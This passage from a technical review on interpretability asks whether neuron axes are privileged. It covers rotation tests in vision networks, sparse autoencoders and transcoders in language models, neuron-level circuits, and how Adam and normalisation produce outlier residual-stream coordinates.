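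However, the vectors didn't always point along the activation function's special directions. In small networks with one more special direction than dimensions, they clustered as far from those directions as possible, while the vectors in larger networks with the same kind of function aligned with them. An activation function can therefore shape a representation without producing a cluster along each special direction.

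This first study had no comparison with an activation function that treats all directions alike. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, added one, replacing tanh with

tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖,

a radial function, which allows every rotation. It agrees with ordinary tanh along the axes, where both turn (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). But for a vector of the same length at 45 degrees, (1.41, 1.41), ordinary tanh gives (0.89, 0.89), while the new function gives (0.68, 0.68).

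Bird trained five autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with the new function, all on small photographs. The activation vectors in the tanh networks clustered narrowly along the axes or the diagonals between them, while those in networks with the new function were spread out much more smoothly. Some deeper networks with the new function formed clusters, but these generally didn't line up with the axes. A comparison using leaky ReLU gave similar results.

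These experiments provide the clearest evidence that activation functions cause alignment, but the networks were tiny, with 18 units in the layer Bird studied in the main comparison. A cluster along an axis also needn't correspond to a human concept. In the first study, Bird found a few units that seemed to have a clear meaning, such as one that separated pictures with sky or water from woodland scenes, but these were hand-picked, and other units showed no such pattern.

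### Could the score itself cause the drop?

Network Dissection can detect only concepts labelled in Broden, so a unit that responds to any other pattern counts as uninterpretable, as Bau and colleagues point out. This makes the absolute number of detectors hard to interpret, but it affects rotated directions too. It could explain an 80% drop only if the missing concepts lay far more often along random directions than along neurons, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

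The thresholds are also arbitrary. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, but no unit could detect a colour that covered more than 12.5% of all pixels. A unit marks only about 0.5% of the pixels, so even if all of those were that colour, the IoU would be below the cut-off of 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Neurons and rotated directions are tested with the same thresholds, so the thresholds are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

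A more serious objection is that rotation changes the distribution of the values. A ReLU neuron is often zero and occasionally large, while a rotated coordinate adds up small contributions from many neurons, so its values are more bell-shaped. The shape alone doesn't lower the score, because the threshold marks the top 0.5% of positions regardless. For instance, squaring a ReLU neuron's values would change their distribution but leave the marked regions almost the same.

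IoU depends on which positions are in that top 0.5%. Suppose each of 256 neurons perfectly detects its own concept, with a value close to 1 on the 1% of positions where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. A neuron's marked region then covers half of its concept and nothing else, so its IoU is 0.5. A direction that gives every neuron a weight of 1/16 or −1/16 has its highest values where several concepts with positive weights coincide. If the concepts appear independently, its IoU with any one of them is about 0.01, well below the cut-off.

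A random direction is therefore a weak baseline. A neuron that responded to three unrelated concepts could still be more interpretable than a mixture of 256 neurons. The 80% drop shows that neurons are less mixed than random directions, but not that each neuron represents a single concept.

The ReLU might also affect the measurement itself. A ReLU neuron's value depends on one weighted sum from the previous layer, while a rotated coordinate combines many such sums after the ReLU has set negative values to zero. Rotating the values just before the ReLU would test this. The neurons' own scores would hardly change, because the ReLU keeps positive values in the same order. If the rotated directions still scored much lower, setting negative values to zero couldn't be the reason for the gap. The comparison by Godfrey and colleagues doesn't settle this, because removing the ReLU changed both how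 the network trained and which values they recorded. Bird's experiments avoid the problem by recording activations before any activation function, but they measure clustering rather than matches with concepts.

### A better basis than the neurons

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, compared neurons with a stronger alternative than a random rotation. They searched, without using concept labels, for a rotation in which each image position strongly activates only a few of the new axes. The search also penalised axes that were hardly ever active, and without this penalty the new axes' total score was worse than the neurons'.

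They avoided the 0.04 cut-off by counting detectors at every possible cut-off and averaging the counts. This is the same as adding up the IoU scores of all the axes. A second measure counts each concept only once, using its best detector. In the last convolutional or pooling layer of four networks, the learned axes scored higher than the neurons on both measures, except in VGG16, where the two were about equal on the second.

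Part of this advantage may come from the thresholds, which were learned for the learned axes but set by the fixed 0.5% rule for the neurons. Even so, the result suggests that a layer's neurons can match concepts better than random directions do but less well than some other set of axes. Directions trained with concept labels covered even more distinct concepts, but they weren't a basis, because there were 660 of them in a 512-dimensional space.

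### What this says about a particular neuron

The rotation tests support the claim that, in the ReLU layers studied, a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to match a labelled concept than a randomly chosen direction. This is a good reason to look at neurons first, but a claim about what a particular neuron detects still needs evidence about that neuron. For example, Zhou and colleagues show that unit 225 in a GoogLeNet responds to both horses and dogs, and that another unit responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. The method keeps only the best label for each unit, so it can hide such mixtures.

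de Varda and colleagues describe the axes of vision networks as strongly privileged, but stress that a privileged axis doesn't have to represent a single feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises neuron-by-neuron methods because neurons often respond to several features, and also because they lack a privileged basis. The first criticism agrees with the examples from GoogLeNet. The second doesn't fit the ReLU layers in AlexNet and ResNet-50, though it may be right for layers like the one tested in ConvNeXt.

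A label may also apply to only one version of a network. When Zhou and colleagues further trained an object-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. Unit 15 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

Even an accurate label doesn't show how the network uses a neuron. The retrained AlexNets did about equally well with rotated activations, so later layers don't require each concept to have its own axis. To find out what one neuron contributes, we have to change it and see how the output changes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines single units' contributions to classification accuracy, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) combines concept labels with experiments that manipulate the units.

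## In language models, are neurons or learned dictionaries the better units?

In language models, directions from a learned dictionary are a stronger alternative to neurons than random directions are, and most recent work on circuits has used dictionaries instead of neurons. A typical reason is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The nonlinearity makes the neuron axes privileged, but they can still be a poor guide to what the layer represents.

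### When features line up with neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, so they could check where each feature ended up. One network had to pass ten features through five ReLU neurons and reconstruct them:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature counted 25% less in the loss than the one before it. Without the first ReLU, a change in W can offset any rotation of h, so the features don't have to align with the neurons. When that ReLU was included, the best solution depended on how often the features were present.

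| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | one feature each |
| 20–50% | three neurons have one feature each, and two share three features |
| about 15% | two neurons have one feature each, and three share five |
| about 12% | one neuron has a single feature, and four share six |
| 5–8% | all five neurons share eight features |
| 4% or less | each feature has its own pair of neurons |

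Five neurons form ten pairs, so in the last row all ten features fit. The table shows the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting.

This network does not need its first ReLU, and training shifts its neurons, where possible, into the positive range, where ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute absolute values, which requires the nonlinearity because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It had 100 features and 40 neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were present 30% of the time, a few neurons were slightly mixed at 10%, and all were highly mixed at 0.1%. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons gave a large weight to one feature and small weights to others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from one feature, while its weaker activations have several causes.

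Many features of language occur much less than 0.1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues point out that references to a person of modest fame probably make up fewer than one token in a million. If large models behave like the toy ones, we should expect them to have many mixed neurons. But the toy features were independent and equally rare, unlike real features, so we can't use these experiments to predict how many neurons are mixed in a real model.

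### Which mixed neurons can a rotation repair?

A rotation can repair neurons that mix features at right angles to each other, like the plural and French features after the 45-degree turn, but it can't undo superposition. Suppose a plane holds three features at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If we choose d₁ and d₂ as the basis, the third feature becomes −d₁ − d₂, so an input that contains only this feature seems to contain negative amounts of the other two. In any other basis, at least one feature is still a mixture of basis vectors.

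A dictionary with all three directions can describe each feature with a single number. But the three directions add up to zero, so d₃ also equals d₁ + d₂ + 2d₃. The usual rule for choosing between these descriptions is to prefer the sparsest one.

Neither a change of basis nor a learned dictionary can separate the features mixed in some neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to assign equal probability to the three remaining tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron,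 even though its activation is the same for A and B and so carries no information that could distinguish them.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its directions

For an activation vector x, the sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_d f + b.

The entries of f are called latents, and each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises the average of

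‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises large latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

This objective doesn't depend on how the activations are rotated. If we replace x with Qx, where Q is orthogonal, we can replace W_e with W_eQᵀ, W_d with QW_d and b with Qb. The input to the ReLU is then

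W_eQᵀ(Qx − Qb) + c = W_e(x − b) + c,

so the latents don't change. The reconstruction becomes Qx̂, and its error has the same length as before. Every dictionary for the original activations therefore has a rotated counterpart with exactly the same loss.

Stretching changes the objective, since multiplying one coordinate by 10 makes squared errors along it count 100 times as much. Training also isn't fully neutral between rotations, because Bricken and colleagues used Adam. But the objective itself doesn't favor neuron axes, so if the dictionary's directions match neurons, the most likely explanation is the structure of the activations.

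### The latents form a new privileged basis

The list f is a point in a larger space with one axis per latent. Because of the ReLU, we can reorder the latents but can't rotate them. The autoencoder replaces one privileged basis with another, and the new axes come from a separate training run rather than from the network.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and latents, up to order and sign. In practice, SAEs often fall well short of this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs shared just 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries are more stable. In *A Testable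 Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a match in a second run, compared with 54.5% in a 32,768-latent dictionary. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

The unstable latents seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Removing latents that almost never recurred had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many as in the comparison with stable latents. The unstable latents also spanned a similar subspace in each run, which suggests that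 they were different axes for the same subspace. But the effective dimension of that subspace is about 60% of the whole space, and even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

Some of a dictionary's structure comes from the sparsity penalty rather than from the network. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for most dogs and (1, 1) for poodles. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "poodle" needs both latents to represent a poodle, and their values sum to 2. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, a single latent with a value of 1.41 is enough. The penalty is lower for this second dictionary, in which the "dog" latent stays at zero for poodles, an effect called absorption. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that an optimal latent never turns on only while another is active, and also explains why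 a general latent splits into narrower ones.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, found that larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to interpret, but could make it harder to isolate a concept.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons, unlike SAE latents, don't require a second training run. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of SAE latents. A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

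The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". There were four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural versions for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The measure m is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To remove a unit, Arora and colleagues set it to its average value over the dataset. They then computed

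faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing).

Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness but removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so a lower score is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with every unit removed. If m is 4.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If m is 1.4 for the model without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

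Arora and colleagues chose the units with the highest attribution scores, which estimate each unit's effect on m. They first computed these scores using integrated gradients, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two versions of a sentence by the average gradient along the way. With this method, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

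A second method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It computes the gradient as if attention weights, normalisation factors and the sigmoid part of SiLU were constants. It also halves gradients that pass through the product in a gated MLP, because multiplying each input by its gradient counts the product twice. For 3 × 4, each factor times its gradient is 12, so the total is 24 instead of 12. With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336) gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

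Arora and colleagues got similar results when they chose the units without the paired sentences. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits made of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Using SAEs with 65,000 latents instead of 16,000 made little difference to the comparison.

They also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with high scores and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

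### Why does the gap between activations and outputs matter?

The MLP output is y = W_down h, so it contains no information that the activations h lack. If g is the gradient of m with respect to y, the gradient with respect to h is W_downᵀg. For a change Δh in the activations, the layer's total attribution is

Δhᵀ(W_downᵀg) = (W_down Δh)ᵀg = Δyᵀg.

When we use a single gradient, as RelP does, the total is therefore the same in both places, and only the number of units sharing it differs. If one neuron accounts for the whole total, its activation carries all of it, but its output vector can spread it over 4,096 residual-stream coordinates. The smaller circuits show that the effects are much more concentrated along neuron axes than residual-stream axes, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the nonlinearity.

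This supports the idea that the neuron basis is privileged, but the comparison changes the number of units as well as the axes. The neurons' output vectors form a dictionary with 3.5 times as many directions as the output has dimensions, and having more directions may make smaller circuits possible. A cleaner test would randomly rotate the 14,336 activations before scoring them. Total attribution would stay the same, but each neuron's share would be spread across all the new coordinates. If circuits in the rotated coordinates were still small, the neuron axes couldn't be the reason for their size.

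An appendix gives more detail on the attributions but doesn't include a rotation test. It reports that scores for MLP activations are more spread out and have more extreme values, so a few units can account for more of the effect. The top-scoring neurons are also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, while the top MLP output coordinates are concentrated in the last two.

The appendix also shows why a small circuit can be hard to interpret. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Many neurons in the circuit have descriptions related to number or agreement, but a language model wrote those descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results on agreement support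 the claim that neurons are efficient units for tracing cause and effect, but don't establish how many of those neurons represent a single concept.

### What people can recognise

The best evidence against neurons comes from a test with people, though it used vision networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026) recruited 481 participants for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* and analysed the answers of 392. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

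For each of 80 neurons in a network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most. They used the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these images to learn ten dictionary directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A by ZDᵀ, where D holds the directions, Z holds the amount of each direction in each image, and neither has negative entries.

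| Experiment | Dictionary directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with similar kinds of objects in both groups | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with the same control | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the controlled ResNet50 experiment, the dictionary reduced errors by more than a third. The control matters because participants could otherwise solve some trials by noticing that one group contained monkeys and the other didn't. The dictionary's directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend. The directions also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

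These directions differed more than slightly from single neurons. Colin and colleagues measured their alignment with the neuron axes on a scale where 0 is a direction spread evenly over all neurons and 1 is a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction spread evenly over about 195 of them would score 0.40.

The study is good evidence that neurons aren't the most recognisable directions in these two networks, but the dictionary relies on the neuron basis. Unlike an SAE's objective, the requirement that D and Z have no negative entries depends on the axes, so the factorisation generally couldn't fit the activations as closely if they were rotated. The dictionaries were also fitted separately around each neuron's top images, so we don't know how people would judge one dictionary for a whole layer. Colin and colleagues add that their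 control only partly prevented guessing by object type. They tested neither SAEs nor language models.

### Finding neurons inside learned dictionaries

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined the directions that dictionaries learn in language models. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation vector. It is trained only on the residual-stream vectors on either side of the block, not on the neuron activations, so if its latents match neurons, that is strong evidence that the neurons are natural units of the computation.

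Many latents in learned dictionaries closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each latent's read and write directions with those of the model's neurons, and called a latent a "neuron feature" if both directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the models, neuron features accounted for 38–83% of all latent activations. They were rare in the early layers of most models.

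They were also more stable. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, two transcoders with 32,000 latents each, trained with different seeds, shared about 9,800 latents, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two transcoders with a million latents each shared 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features. The larger dictionaries had about 30 times as many latents but only slightly more than twice as many stable ones.

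The exact counts depend partly on how Shabalin and Piotrowski compute the direction a gated neuron reads. They add or subtract the neuron's two sets of input weights, depending on the sign of its activation. But the scale of the "up" weights is arbitrary. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, multiplying one by 10 lowers the cosine of a perfect match from 1 to 0.77. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before combining them would avoid this.

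The starting weights also matter. When training started from neuron directions, the share of latents whose reading direction had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. The objective evidently has many almost equally good solutions. But random starting directions are nearly perpendicular to any particular neuron, so the starting weights can't explain the neuron features found from random starts.

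Neurons also worked well as a replacement for the full MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations and trained a linear map to correct the result. The model's predictions stayed closer to those of the original model than with transcoders, although the MLP outputs were less accurate. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the predictions.

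Dictionaries still had clear advantages. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder latent contained the phrase. This almost never happened with neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their highest activations, but much harder to interpret across their full range of activations, as we would expect from the toy neurons with one large weight and several small ones. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons were active, while transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour.

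These comparisons used automated scores and mostly dense models, in which every neuron is available for every token. For late layers of such models, it is sensible to start with the strongest neuron activations, because they don't depend on a dictionary, whose latents can change with its random seed. A dictionary may reveal more about rare phrases, early layers or a neuron's weaker activations, but its latents should recur across seeds before we treat them as the model's own units.

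## Why do some residual-stream coordinates take extreme values?

In large transformers, some residual-stream coordinates take extreme values, like the one that dominated cosine similarities in XLNet. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change a transformer's outputs, so we would expect no single coordinate to stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Elhage and colleagues, investigates why these extreme values line up with coordinates.

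A network may need very large activations along some direction. But if that direction were random, each of the d coordinates would typically have only about 1/√d of the activation's magnitude, or 3% in a stream with 1,280 coordinates. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the same coordinates of a public model are extreme whatever the input text, and that the most extreme values occur at the first token.

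### The kurtosis test

To avoid an arbitrary threshold for "extreme", Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of a vector's coordinates. We can draw a random direction by sampling each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector to length 1. If all features have random directions, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors, so its coordinates should also look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A value well above 3, averaged over many tokens, means a few coordinates are larger than random directions would produce.

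Suppose a vector has 999 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution and one coordinate equal to 20. The average squared value is about (999 + 400)/1,000 = 1.4, and the average fourth power is about (2,997 + 160,000)/1,000 = 163. Dividing 163 by 1.4² gives a kurtosis of about 83. Kurtosis is so sensitive to the large coordinate because that coordinate contributes 98% of the sum of the fourth powers, compared with 29% of the squared length.

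After a random rotation, the large coordinate typically adds only 20/√1,000, or about 0.6, to each new coordinate. The new coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

A basis can be privileged even if the kurtosis is 3. This would happen if each coordinate held its own feature and the features' strengths were normally distributed. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. A kurtosis below 3 can also be evidence of a privileged basis. For example, a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of about 1, which a random rotation would raise to about 3.

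Published kurtosis figures aren't always comparable. Some researchers report excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) averages each coordinate's squared values over many inputs before computing kurtosis. The resulting measure is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and equals the number of coordinates when only one is nonzero.

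### Ruling out causes in a 200-million-parameter model

Elhage and colleagues ran all their experiments on a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates had values above 6 or below −6 on at least one token. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the stored coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same values.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction and gains depend on the axes, but the outliers don't require this dependence. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm instead, and it performed as well as the original, with similar or even higher kurtosis. LayerNorm might still favour some axes if nothing else did.

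Another possible cause was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might avoid this by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained weights of the single-scale model barely changed its loss, so the trained model doesn't depend on its original axes for precision.

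Rounding could still matter during training, when the model computes gradients. To test this, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation when reading from the stream and its inverse when writing to it, so all the layers' weights shared one basis but the stream used another. In the other model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a basis.

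Both models trained about as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. But in the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when Elhage and colleagues measured the activations in the basis of the layers' weights. In the model with independent rotations, only small tails appeared in that basis, mostly in early layers.

The outliers thus follow the axes in which the computer stores the weights, and they become large only when many layers share those axes. This is strong evidence against the rounding explanation, because the stream had no outliers in the coordinates where the additions took place. It also suggests that the cause may be Adam's separate scaling of each weight's updates. Elhage and colleagues inferred this by elimination and didn't train a model without Adam, so they didn't rule out another cause.

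### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If we rotate the weights by R, the gradient becomes Rg and the step becomes −ηRg, which is the original step rotated by R. Training from the rotated weights therefore produces a rotated copy of the original run.

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, the change in each weight is

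−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about η.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.1. Gradient descent takes the step (−0.3, −0.1), and Adam takes the step (−0.1, −0.1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent now takes the step (−0.14, −0.28), which rotates back to (−0.3, −0.1). Adam again takes the step (−0.1, −0.1), but this rotates back to (−0.14, 0). Adam has moved in a different direction because we stored the same weights in different coordinates.

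Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how this effect changes training speed. They rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the step back. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%, but hardly slowed a ResNet-50. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit did no harm. Using axes computed from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient sped up GPT-2's training, so the stored axes are better for Adam than random ones but not the best available. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the paper, identifies how close Adam's update is to an orthogonal matrix as a promising predictor of these differences.

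These slowdowns are consistent with the finding that models with rotated residual streams train normally. Elhage and colleagues mixed weights only within each matrix, whereas the largest slowdowns came from mixing weights across the whole network.

The axes can also affect which solution training finds. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that slightly rotating the data can make Adam's linear classifier worse than the one gradient descent finds. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the effect more directly by training pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, but with one model's queries and keys rotated inside each head. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent, up to rounding, but diverged on the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their query-key products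 differed by 56%.

Singh also gives a test for other algorithms. For a matrix of weights with gradient G, a rule that uses only the current gradient respects rotations on one side of the matrix exactly when we can write its step as H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a function that returns a matrix. Rotating G to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the step rotates as well. Gradient descent passes this test. Muon and Shampoo, two newer algorithms that treat each weight matrix as a whole, also respect these rotations, even when they use information from earlier steps. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor don't respect them. A version of Adam with a single adaptive step size for all the weights does, so Adam's dependence on the basis comes from adapting the step size separately for each coordinate.

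### Training without Adam's preferred axes

The simplest test is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of data. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 under Adam but stays near 0 under SGD with momentum. But SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differ in more than how they treat the axes.

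Kaul and colleagues made a closer comparison with OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in a different fixed, random basis for each group of weights and rotates each step back. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and two changes to the architecture: a single scale in the normalisation, and a modified softmax that let a head's attention weights add up to less than 1, so that it could attend to nothing. Each of the last three rows of the table shows the result of undoing one of these changes.

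| Training algorithm and architecture | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, RMSNorm with a gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

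The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the best evidence that the axes Adam uses matter. Both adapt their step sizes in the same way and reach nearly the same perplexity in the same number of steps, but only Adam produces outliers.

The last three rows show that changing Adam's axes isn't enough to prevent outliers. Gains for individual coordinates are another reason training favours the stored axes, which may explain why outliers return when the gains are included. This also fits the earlier result of Elhage and colleagues, who removed the gains but kept Adam, leaving one of the two causes in place.

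The softmax result is harder to interpret. An ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, and heads that have no useful information to add tend to attend to the first token. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis at later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, also with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam made almost no difference, leaving the kurtosis at later tokens at about 170.

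He et al. tested SOAP, which runs Adam in axes estimated from the gradients and updated during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard LayerNorm, SOAP reduced their measure of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity also improved, from 15.40 to 14.80, so the lower kurtosis didn't come from worse training.

They also varied Adam's constant ε. When ε is much larger than √v, the step is close to −ηm/ε, which is gradient descent with momentum. Increasing ε therefore gradually reduces Adam's dependence on the axes. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed training considerably. Smaller learning rates also reduced outliers, sometimes without slowing training.

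However, He and colleagues also kept the peak below 10 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary Adam settings. They removed the usual normalisation layers, scaled down each block's contribution to the residual stream, and normalised the queries and keys to keep training stable. The model's loss matched that of the standard design. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam-like algorithms, so Adam alone isn't sufficient to cause them.

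### Muon and outlier-free pretraining

Muon trains almost as fast per step as Adam, so it can be used to test the explanation in larger models. It averages each gradient matrix over recent steps and, if the average has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, uses UVᵀ as the update, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Rotating the matrix's inputs or outputs rotates the update in the same way, so Muon doesn't favour the stored axes.

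Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Muon is slow on embedding matrices, so most versions used Adam for those. Some versions used a normalisation with one scale for all coordinates. Some also had a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. These matrices can spread outliers from the Adam-trained embeddings over many coordinates.

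| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361.35 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, extra matrices | 703.23 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single-scale normalisation | 66.69 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, both changes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam in most of the network hardly reduced the kurtosis. It approached zero only when Park and colleagues also removed the gains and separated the embeddings' axes from those of the residual stream. This supports the view that several parts of training can favour the stored axes and one of them is enough to produce outliers. The table has no Adam-trained version with both architectural changes, so it doesn't show how much of the final improvement depends on Muon. Kaul and colleagues still found a kurtosis of 140 in their Adam-trained model with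 single-scale normalisation, which suggests that removing the gains alone wouldn't be enough.

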